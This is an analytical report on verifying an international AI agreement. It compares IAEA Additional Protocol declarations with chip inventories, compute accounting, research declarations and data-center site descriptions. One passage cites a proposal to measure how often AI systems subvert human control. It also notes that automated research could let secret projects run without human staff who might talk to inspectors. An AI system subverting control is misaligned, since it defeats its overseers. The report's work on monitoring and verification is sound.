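Inspectors lost far more access after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Further attacks began in February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller declared location, and that inspectors had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant site. The IAEA does not know the exact location of one of the others, a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel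 complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not go in to check the stock.

Little had changed by late 2026. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, on an IAEA report of 13 November. The IAEA proposed a gradual return. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The missing declarations are now a small part of the problem, because Iran is also withholding access that its older, binding agreement requires.

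### Can declarations work without intelligence?

Neither country provides an example of a declaration exposing secret work that the IAEA had no earlier reason to ask about. The IAEA had already been asking about South Korea's laser center for 20 months. The other leads came from samples, open sources, exiles and a stolen archive.

A tip has limited value if inspectors cannot follow it up, as with Tarmiya before the 1991 war. In Iran in 2020, the IAEA could request visits and take samples, though it had to wait months for access. Declarations may also prevent some violations. A government that drops a secret project because it would have to describe the laboratory leaves nothing for inspectors to find, so a list of discoveries understates the benefit by an unknown amount.

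An AI agreement would need its own sources of leads, such as satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and whistleblowers. It would also need to act on them faster. South Korea took more than six years to explain two particles of plutonium-bearing material, whereas a large training run can finish in a few months.

### How many states take part

According to the IAEA (2025), 144 states had Protocols in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026.

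For 2025, the IAEA drew the "broader conclusion" for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which gives the main figures from the agency's Safeguards Implementation Report. The total was also 75 for 2024, when IAEA figures included Morocco for the first time.

Another 63 states have both agreements but no broader conclusion, because the IAEA is still evaluating whether they have any undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can be in this group through no fault of its own. Ukraine, for example, is in it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

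So having a Protocol in force does not show that a state is complying with its safeguards obligations. A broader conclusion means that the IAEA has evaluated all the available evidence and found no sign of diversion or undeclared work, which is weaker than proof that there is none.

### The states that refuse

At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many of them have little nuclear activity. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt matter more because they have substantial nuclear programs and have refused the Protocol as a matter of policy.

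All three can point out that the NPT requires only the comprehensive agreement. The European Union replies that the comprehensive agreement and the Protocol together are now the verification standard, and that the IAEA needs the Protocol to give credible assurance about undeclared work. Both points are correct, so a state can meet its legal obligations and still leave the IAEA unable to say whether it is hiding anything.

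Brazil also objects to the unequal burden. Its 2008 National Defense Strategy ruled out any new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Supporters of the Protocol reply that a hidden weapons program would threaten a country's neighbors whatever the United States or Russia did with their arsenals. That is a good reason to want inspections, but it does not answer the complaint that countries without nuclear weapons continue to accept new duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals.

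Brazil has industrial secrets to protect as well. It enriches uranium with its own centrifuges at Resende and is developing a reactor for a submarine. In 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges in full, so Brazil and the agency had to negotiate another way to verify the plant. The Protocol's managed access is meant for such cases.

Argentina and Brazil also argue that they already inspect each other. They have done so since 1991 through a joint agency, ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, accepted this kind of regional arrangement as an alternative to the Protocol for buyers of enrichment technology. As former rivals, the two countries have a strong motive to watch each other, but ABACC mainly checks the accounts of declared material, so it has much the same weakness as the IAEA's older safeguards.

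Egypt objects to accepting more inspections under the Protocol while its neighbor Israel, which has never joined the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, avoids comprehensive safeguards. Other Arab states, including Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, have brought Protocols into force anyway, so the grievance need not prevent a state from joining. But refusal is one of the few ways Egypt can press for a change in Israel's position.

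### Is the Protocol still too weak?

Olli Heinonen, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 2005 to 2010, has argued by contrast that the Protocol's authority is too narrow in hard cases. Iran's first period under the Protocol supports his view. In September 2005, while Iran was still applying it, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that inspectors needed more than the Protocol required: access to individuals, purchasing documents, dual-use equipment and certain military workshops.

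In South Korea, inspectors interviewed scientists and examined records without a dispute over their powers, because the government chose to cooperate. A state with more to hide could hold inspectors to the exact limits of the Protocol's text. Wider powers would help in such a state if it accepted them, but they would also make governments that already find the Protocol too demanding less willing to accept it.

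## What would the same kind of declaration cover in an AI agreement?

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement treat AI chips the way IAEA safeguards treat nuclear material. A chip inventory would correspond to material accounting. An expanded declaration would cover everything else a state reports, such as the buildings around its data centers, its chip factories, its exports and its plans.

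Chips correspond only loosely to nuclear material. In some ways a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it is a machine that makes the dangerous product without becoming part of it. The IAEA counts uranium and plutonium because a bomb has to contain one of them, whereas an AI agreement would count chips because the other inputs to a model are harder to count.

### Why chips, and not weights, training runs or researchers?

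Model weights are closest to what an agreement would be trying to control, but they can't be accounted for the way uranium is. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but when someone copies a model's weights, the original is still there and the inventory still balances.

States could report training runs, and some proposals would require it. But to check whether a state had reported all its runs, inspectors would have to know what its chips had been doing, so they would still need to count the chips.

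Researchers are a more serious alternative because there are fairly few of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A government could keep track of many of them. But inspectors have no equivalent for researchers of the seals used on nuclear material, and the same person can work on a permitted model and a forbidden one on the same day.

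*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six resources used in AI development (chips, data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and water) by how specialized each is and how large a physical footprint it has. Inspectors intrude less on unrelated business when they count a specialized resource. Data and algorithms take up very little space. Power plants are easy to find, but electricity has many other uses. Only high-end chips do fairly well on both criteria.

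Chips also come from few places. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors), and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory used in accelerators. Inspectors could therefore start an inventory at the factories, although China's growing chip industry complicates this. The IAEA had no such starting point for the uranium that Iraq produced in secret.

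The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its reporting threshold or slow the research that reduces the computation needed.

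### Accounting for chip time

Even a perfect inventory would not tell inspectors what the chips had been doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a second kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. The operator of a data center keeps a record of its chips' activities, inspectors verify the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. In the style of a material balance:

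*unaccounted chip time = (number of chips × time) − verified use − verified idle time*

Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and inspectors review 100 days, or one million chip-days. The operator can account for 95 percent of that time. At 40 percent of full speed, the remaining 50,000 chip-days could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The MIRI draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24, so a 5 percent gap at one data center would be enough to hide a violation.

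Inspectors could narrow the gap by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, or by comparing the record with the chips' power use. The technology for both methods is still immature. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away, but they expect most of the other methods they survey to need years of development.

### Which checks would an expanded declaration help?

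Baker and colleagues use the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to identify four things that inspectors must verify. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the kind of information that Article 2 covers.

| What inspectors must verify | How a state could cheat | What an expanded declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are as described | Report a training run as work for customers | A little: research entries might contradict the report |
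| Declared uses follow the rules | Report a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval | Almost nothing |
| Declared clusters have no hidden uses | Train a second model on declared chips and leave it out of the records | Some: operating data might show unexplained activity |
| No undeclared clusters exist | Keep more chips in another hall or another city | Most: buildings, factories, exports, retired chips and plans could all provide leads |

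The last row covers the Tuwaitha problem. Suppose exporters report sending 20,000 accelerators to a country whose register lists 15,000. Inspectors would have a reason to ask about the other 5,000 before anyone had found a secret data center. If the government replied that the chips had broken, its report on retired chips should include them. If it said they were in storage, it would have to name a building that inspectors could ask to see.

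An expanded declaration would do much less against a state that trained a forbidden model on chips it had declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a government planning to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch, so an agreement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Better reports on buildings and exports would help little if inspectors could not tell what the state was running on its declared chips.

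To verify compliance, Baker and colleagues suggest using security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They would add whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes plausible designs, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

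How much an expanded declaration matters therefore depends on what the agreement limits. If it only capped the total computing power a state could own, inspectors would not need to know how anyone used the chips. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would then only need to search for undeclared clusters, which is where an expanded declaration helps most. An agreement that restricted particular models would need all four checks.

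### Krawec's comparison of IAEA tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The tools fall into three groups, depending on whether the information comes from the state, the IAEA's own work or elsewhere. Krawec considers how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how long it would take.

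Three examples show the range of ratings:

- **A database of public information: high.** The IAEA has a system that collects news, journal articles, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts then check what it finds. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from governments or companies.
- **Voluntary reporting: medium.** States can give the IAEA more than their agreements require. AI companies already publish "system cards" about their models' abilities and risks, and they could add summaries of compute use or the results of safety tests. This depends on their willingness.
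- **A hardware inventory: low.** Companies would list the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in each data center. No international body has the power to make them do it.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon someone could start. The hardware inventory gets a low rating because there is no agreement yet, so the rating is not a reason to leave an inventory out of a future one. Inspectors would learn more from a mandatory list of chips than from a collection of news reports, although the reports could help them find mistakes in the list.

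None of the three examples is an Article 2 declaration. The IAEA's voluntary scheme overlaps with Article 2 on trade and research, but none of the examples covers descriptions of buildings, equipment factories, exempted material, waste or ten-year plans. The Protocol went furthest beyond material accounting in those categories, so an AI agreement has the least existing work to draw on there.

### What would existing proposals have states report?

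The MIRI draft comes closest to a full set of declarations. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations, approved and monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricted some research. By 2025 developers had trained many models above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

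Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so small undeclared clusters would be a slow way to break the rules. States would have to provide:

- a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available and connections, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and then at least every 90 days
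- the code, data and estimated computation for each training run above 10^22 operations, before it starts
- 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, which the coalition's technical body would have to approve
- an account of broken and surplus chips, which would stay on the books until officials certified their destruction.

If another state raised a concern, the government would have five days to clarify. The draft's deadlines are tighter than the Protocol's, which makes sense because chips are easy to move and training runs are short.

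The draft is also narrower than the Protocol because it doesn't require states to describe the other buildings on a data-center campus or report their plans for the next decade. To find hidden clusters, it relies on chip-production controls, national intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice.

Those inspections have a serious weakness, because every member of the coalition's Executive Council would have to agree to them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also run their own verification efforts, but intelligence about a suspicious building would not give inspectors access to it.

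Scher and Thiergart survey verification methods rather than propose treaty text. Under their approach, states would report where their chips are and let inspectors visit to count them. Cameras could help confirm that declared chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several locations. As a result, even data centers with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

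The Protocol's site descriptions help inspectors search around sites they already know about. A declaration modeled on them could miss hidden chips, since a government could put those chips in a dozen ordinary buildings, none of them near a declared campus. Production and export records would then be more useful than a map of the campus, because they could show that chips were missing even if inspectors didn't know where to look.

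In the Uppsala University blog post *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 verification measures in 33 arms control treaties. They found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For AI, they propose a new organization whose permanent monitoring network would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in cloud use and information that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or a request from a member state.

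Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. That could get around both the veto in the MIRI draft and the reluctance that kept the IAEA from requesting special inspections before 1991. The members would first have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that for later work.

One proposal for monitoring power and cloud use takes the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which has 337 facilities, as one of its models. A seismic station can detect an explosion whether or not the responsible government reports it, but much of the information about power and cloud use would come from the governments and companies under inspection, who could falsify it. The proposed network would therefore depend partly on declarations, and inspectors would still need ways to check them.

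### Article 2 and its AI counterparts

The table pairs each category in Article 2 with the closest AI equivalent. Where the last column names a source, that source proposes reporting or monitoring at least part of the AI item. It does not match the item to Article 2, so the pairing is an inference. Where the column says "Analogy", the AI item is an inference too.

| Article 2 category | AI counterpart | Basis |
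|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) Government-linked fuel-cycle research | Government-linked research on training methods and AI chips | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.a.(ii) Extra operating data from nuclear facilities | Records of workloads, power use and network traffic at data centers | Scher and colleagues; Baker and colleagues |
| 2.a.(iii) Every building on a nuclear site | Every building on a data-center campus | Analogy |
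| 2.a.(iv) Annex I manufacturing | Factories that make chipmaking machines and other key inputs | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.a.(v) Mines, concentration plants and their output | Chip factories, their capacity and their output | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.a.(vi) Stocks of less pure uranium and thorium | Chips and memory awaiting assembly or installation | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.a.(vii) Exempted nuclear material | Chips in clusters too small for full monitoring | Analogy |
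| 2.a.(viii) Waste on which safeguards have ended | Retired, broken and surplus chips | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.a.(ix) Exports of Annex II items, and import confirmations | Exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines, and confirmation that they arrived | Scher and colleagues; Andersson Sundén and colleagues (export data) |
| 2.a.(x) Ten-year fuel-cycle plans | Planned data centers, chip factories and power supplies | Analogy |
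| 2.b.(i) Private research on sensitive fuel-cycle steps | Private research on training methods and AI chips | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.b.(ii) Activities outside a site that may be linked to it | Nearby buildings that may share a campus's power or network | Analogy |
| 2.c Clarifications on request | Answers to questions about any entry | Scher and colleagues; Baker and colleagues |

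## Which research would have to be declared?

An AI agreement would need to cover research that lets developers train better models on the chips they already have, even when the research uses very few chips. The closest nuclear equivalent is Article 2.a.(i) of the Additional Protocol, which covers nuclear fuel cycle research that involves the state but uses no nuclear material.

### Research without nuclear material

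Before the Protocol, a state could develop much of the equipment for making bomb material without reporting anything. The IAEA gives the example of centrifuges, which engineers can develop to an advanced stage before putting any uranium in them. The same is true of some equipment for separating plutonium from used fuel.

Article 2.a.(i) applies to such work "carried out anywhere" if the state funds, specifically authorizes, controls or commissions it. Ruritania therefore declares its part in a nuclear waste study in another country, Uratopia, even though the participants have so far only reviewed the literature and planned the project.

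The Protocol's negotiators disagreed about how far this duty should go. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop all reporting of research that didn't involve nuclear material, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The committee kept the requirement, and its chairman agreed with the British delegation that the article covered all research linked in any way to the state. Research with no state involvement comes under the weaker duty in Article 2.b.(i), and only if it concerns enrichment, separating plutonium from used fuel or processing certain waste.

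Article 18.a limits the subject matter to seven areas:

- conversion, which changes nuclear material from one chemical form to another
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, where scientists study chain reactions at very low power
- reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, except for repackaging and similar steps.

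The article excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". It also excludes work on medical, agricultural, hydrological and industrial radioisotope applications, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance.

### The two-question test

The first guidelines, from 1997, mostly repeated the Protocol's wording, and experience showed that states needed more help. In 2004 the IAEA added two questions for deciding whether research is basic:

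1. If the research succeeds, will it have a direct application?
2. Does that application relate, at least in part, to developing one of the seven listed processes?

A state should report the project if both answers are yes. Suppose chemists are measuring how fast reactions occur. If they need the results to develop a way of reprocessing used fuel, the state should report the project. If they want to recover a radioisotope for medicine, the state need not report it, because the work has a direct application but not to a listed process.

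Computer simulations and feasibility studies can also pass both tests. Engineers at Ruritania's university are writing software to calculate how nuclear fuel changes inside a reactor. They handle no fuel, but they want to help power companies get more energy from it, so Ruritania declares the project under "reactors".

Research on reactor safety is reportable for a similar reason. Engineers can't design a reactor without working out how to control it and how to remove heat if the coolant escapes, so the IAEA treats this research as part of developing the reactor. A study of the long-term effects of low radiation doses is exempt because it concerns health. Work on a device for checking the pipes in a reactor's cooling system is also exempt because it counts as improving maintenance. The IAEA accepts that some safety projects will be hard to classify and recommends that states ask it about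 them.

### How a university reports its research

Governments have to get this information from researchers who may never have heard of the Protocol. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission does so with a short handout, *What Canadian Researchers and Research Institutions Need to Know*. It lists the seven areas and the 1 March deadline for research institutions to declare the previous year's work. The Commission prepares its report to the IAEA in March, well before the 15 May deadline.

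The handout leaves out the exemption for basic research, and it does not ask scientists to work out whether the state is involved in their project. Anyone who is unsure can e-mail the Commission. This division of work is sensible because officials can remove an unnecessary entry but can't add a project they have never heard of.

### AI research that uses few chips

In AI, the counterpart is research that uses little regulated compute but changes what compute can do. A new method that halves the computation needed to train a model has the same effect on training as doubling the number of chips, but the chip inventory does not change.

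Such research often needs little equipment. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in pretraining (the main stage of training) for two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. The MIRI draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a similar share of these innovations could have come from clusters that nobody had to register. That share may fall, because Barnett finds that the requirements of the more resource-intensive innovations double each year.

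An AI version of Article 18.a could define declarable research as work specifically related to developing any of the following:

- methods that reduce the computation needed to train or run general-purpose AI models
- methods that make such models more capable without more computation, including better training data
- methods for training a model across separate sites or on consumer hardware
- the design of AI chips
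- the manufacture of AI chips and their memory
- AI systems that can do any of this research themselves.

The definition would exclude theoretical and basic research, uses of AI in a particular field such as medicine, and studies of how AI affects people. States would declare the projects they were involved in, however little compute those projects used.

The table applies the IAEA's two questions to four invented projects.

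| Project | Direct application? | Listed area? | Declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that trains models with 30 percent less computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that trains one model across 20 small data centers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An interpretability study that looks for signs of deception inside a finished model | Yes | Only if developers also plan to use the results to improve models | Depends on its purpose |
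| A mathematical proof about how much data an idealized model needs | No | Does not arise | No |

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally, is the hardest of the four to classify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes direct applications such as detecting hidden behavior and removing dangerous abilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how much practical value these techniques add. This uncertainty does not change the answer to the first question, which assumes the research succeeds.

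The second question is harder to answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes how researchers could use interpretability studies to find faults in a common training method and suggest improvements. If the improvements also made the model more capable, the study that led to them would contribute in part to a listed area, and the state should declare it.

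The theory paper is exempt only while its authors are not working toward an application. In AI, such work can start quickly. A researcher who reads the proof in January could start testing a training method based on it the same week, but under the Protocol's timetable, the state would not have to report those tests until 15 May of the following year, 16 months later. Research declarations could instead follow the 90-day schedule that the MIRI draft sets for chip registers.

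### What a project description would contain

The IAEA asks for seven pieces of information about each project. The table shows them for a fuel-making oven from Ruritania's sample declaration and for an invented AI project.

| Point | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Design and testing of an oven for nuclear fuel pellets | Training language models with 4-bit numbers |
| Project number | RU-00-11 | AI-14 |
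| State's connection | Government funding | Government grant to a university |
| Work | Design and build a prototype | Train small models on eight H100s |
| Objectives and progress | Meet set temperature requirements; design nearly complete | Use 30 percent less computation; half the tests complete |
| Intended application, if not obvious | Clear from the title | Training general-purpose models |
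| Foreign partner, if any | None listed | A laboratory abroad |

Each entry also gives the organization and the exact address. A state should report a canceled project one last time, so that it does not simply disappear from the list. The seven points do not require scientists' names.

### Restricted research in the MIRI draft

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers much the same subjects, but it would restrict the research as well as require states to report it. Scher and colleagues list better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training, chip design and chip manufacturing. A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled. Controlled activities could continue under monitoring, but states could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

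Whether research had to be declared would often depend on the agreement's wording. The draft covers training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A method that reduces computation by 30 percent might or might not qualify. The web version of *Article VIII* omits these qualifiers and covers any improvement to frontier training methods that makes models more capable or AI development more efficient. An agreement could use the broad wording for declarations and the narrow wording for the ban, so that officials would know about projects near the ban's threshold before any crossed it.

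Article IX describes how to check compliance. Each state would have an agency that stayed in contact with researchers in neighboring fields, punished violations and gave people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. International checks could include interviews, auditors inside selected organizations, and monitoring of where certain researchers work. The web version adds monitoring of their whereabouts. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for tracking employment, a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

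Declarations under the AI agreement would cover controlled research, but inspectors would have to find prohibited research in other ways, because nobody would declare a project that the agreement banned. The NPT, by contrast, allows its members to do research on enrichment, so a government that declares a centrifuge project admits no wrongdoing.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 possible measures. The closest to Article 2.a.(i) is pre-registration, in which an organization submits its plans for controlled research before starting it. If inspectors later found prohibited work at the organization, either officials had misjudged the plan or the organization had evaded registration, and evasion would be hard to pass off as an accident. However, researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to, which weakens pre-registration.

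Registering projects would intrude less on private life than tracking people. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But a register would reveal little about a researcher who worked in secret, so the draft also relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

### Safety research that also improves capabilities

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer should divide its chips between improving models, making them safer and serving customers. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can advance capabilities. In the model, a developer loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before knowing how well the research will work, unless that research also makes models more capable.

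This overlap is a serious problem for any rule that favors safety research, because it gives developers a reason to relabel their other work as safety research. Requiring them to declare both kinds would remove much of that incentive. The Protocol similarly makes reactor safety research reportable, so a state does not have to decide whether a cooling system is mainly a safety measure or part of a better reactor.

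The drawback would be a longer list, with more paperwork for small safety groups and more entries for analysts to read. The IAEA limits this burden by asking only for a general description of each program or project. For AI, that would mean one entry for a research project, even if it included hundreds of experiments.

### Small experiments leave few traces

Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s too small for inspectors to find reliably. Running at 40 percent of full speed, such a cluster could do 10^21 operations in less than four days, which would have been roughly enough for half the innovations in Barnett's study. South Korea's secret laser experiment was also small, but it left equipment that inspectors could sample. An AI experiment may leave only files, which a researcher can delete or move.

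However, developers report that many ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so they often need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher suggests that inspectors check training code on monitored chips for new methods. If a state registered a training run that used an efficient method found in no publication or research declaration, inspectors could ask who developed it and where, much as the IAEA asks about a centrifuge that no factory has reported making.

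A state with a large secret data center could avoid this check by doing both the experiments and the final training there. Scher regards such data centers as the hardest problem in verifying research limits. Whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be more effective than any declaration at detecting covert projects.

Legal penalties might deter many researchers. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Requiring researchers to declare their work, without banning it, would reduce it much less, since they could continue once they had declared it.

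### A description can give away the idea

The sample entry for Ruritania's oven would not help another country build one. A competitor reading the AI entry, however, would learn that training with 4-bit numbers is worth trying and that the goal is a 30 percent saving. A skilled team might need little more than that to start its own tests. Scher notes that secrets about AI methods are often small pieces of knowledge, so they are hard to protect.

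The MIRI draft would make this problem worse for the two leading countries. Its technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American laboratory that declared a new method would therefore be describing it to the Chinese government, and a Chinese laboratory would be describing its methods to the American government. Either country might accept this for prohibited methods that neither could use, but would find it harder to accept for controlled research that could still bring an advantage.

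States could write vaguer entries, such as "numerical methods for more efficient training", though these would be less useful to analysts. The details could also stay at the laboratory. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organization's code, which inspectors could audit later. If the ledger held only digital fingerprints of the files, inspectors could confirm, without reading the files in advance, that nobody had altered the records.

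Software could also review the code and report to inspectors only whether the code broke the rules. Both sides would have to trust that the software was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it had checked all the code. These problems are unsolved, so an early agreement would probably have to rely on general descriptions and follow-up questions.

### When AI systems do the research

One way to judge a project's size is to count its researchers, and the key ones may be few enough for inspectors to track. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget.

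Automation makes a headcount less informative. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they had reached the top of the benchmark that measures this. Anthropic also says that its model Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. These are a company's figures about its own product, and writing code is only part of research. Still, they suggest that a team of 50 can now do far more than its size would indicate.

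A declaration could cover automation directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes that companies and outside organizations track how research spending divides between labor and capital, how researchers use their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. An AI agreement could add an eighth point to the project description, stating which AI systems worked on the project, on which declared chips and for how long. Inspectors could compare this information with the data center's record of chip time.

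Scher sees advantages and disadvantages in automating AI research. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy, and once they can do the research alone, a secret project will no longer need human experts who might talk to inspectors. The project will still need chips, so research declarations will depend more heavily on a complete chip inventory as automation advances.

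## How would an AI data-center campus be described?

Thousands of accelerators need a building, a large power supply and cooling. A government that wanted to hide some of them might put them on a campus it had already declared, which would have all three and where a few more deliveries would attract no attention. Iraq used its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha in much the same way. Article 2.a.(iii) of the Additional Protocol makes such concealment harder by requiring a state to describe every building on each nuclear site.

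### Every building, down to the cafeteria

Under the Protocol, states provide a general description of each building and its use, the contents if the use doesn't make them obvious, and a map. The IAEA guidelines add the number of floors and the approximate floor area. Temporary structures count as buildings. States don't have to report a building's past use, but the IAEA finds this helpful, especially if the building once held nuclear material.

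The IAEA's sample forms for Ruritania list 26 entries for the research site, AEC-NRC. Three cover the reactor, the fuel laboratory and the small enrichment plant. Others cover hot cells and waste laboratories, but the list also includes a 1,100-square-meter cafeteria, a visitor center and four security gates.

The declaration would list every building on the campus, even those that raise no suspicion, such as the cafeteria. An analyst could then match each roof on a satellite image to an entry, and a roof without an entry would be worth asking about. If states could leave out buildings they considered irrelevant, a missing entry would mean very little.

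Building entries can also suggest future plans. The power house at Ruritania's nuclear power plant, for example, has space for the turbines a planned second reactor would need. An analyst could check whether that reactor appears in the ten-year plan.

The Protocol's paperwork is modest. The US government's draft *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2008) calls for one form per building and estimates that about 129 respondents would spend a total of 3,357 hours a year on all their Protocol reports, or 26 hours each. Listing buildings should not burden data-center operators much either, because they already have floor plans and electrical drawings.

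### Who draws the boundary?

Under Article 18.b, the state marks out the site when it gives the IAEA the design of a nuclear facility. The site must include nearby installations that provide or use essential services, such as hot cells and waste stores, and buildings for Annex I manufacturing, regardless of who owns them. It can also include buildings just outside the fence, and the guidelines give a training center and computing services as examples.

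The IAEA knows about the three buildings that Ruritania sold off from AEC-NRC because they were inside the boundary in the earlier design information. The new map shows the old boundary as a dotted line.

Moving the boundary also removes buildings from the area where inspectors can request access without a specific suspicion, so a government could gain a lot by excluding a building it wants to hide.

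The EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), which covers 13 member states without nuclear weapons, offers one safeguard against this. The state and the European Community draw the boundary together, and both must declare the site. An AI agreement could similarly require a second body to approve each campus boundary.

A nuclear facility also remains a declared site after it closes, until the state has removed or disabled the essential equipment and the IAEA agrees that the facility is decommissioned. The Protocol calls a facility "closed-down" when it has stopped operating and no longer holds nuclear material, but its equipment could still work. Inspectors can visit to confirm that a facility has been decommissioned.

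The same rule would suit data centers. An operator can remove the chips from a hall and leave its power and cooling systems ready for new chips. The hall should stay on the list until the operator has dismantled those systems too.

### Asking about a building down the road

If the IAEA thinks a place outside a site might be functionally related to that site, Article 2.b.(ii) lets the agency ask what happens there and who is responsible. The article sets no maximum distance. Ruritania answers questions about the machine-tool factory near AEC-NRC, two railway warehouses that store heavy transport casks, and a factory that makes steel vessels for the chemical industry, 7.8 kilometers from its power plant.

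The state must make "every reasonable effort" to answer. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Mexico objected during the negotiations that this wording was imprecise and might create loopholes. The committee's chairman kept the wording on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort.

Ruritania's reply is dated 34 days after the IAEA's request, which would be too slow for AI. The five-day limit for clarifications in the MIRI draft treaty would be a better model.

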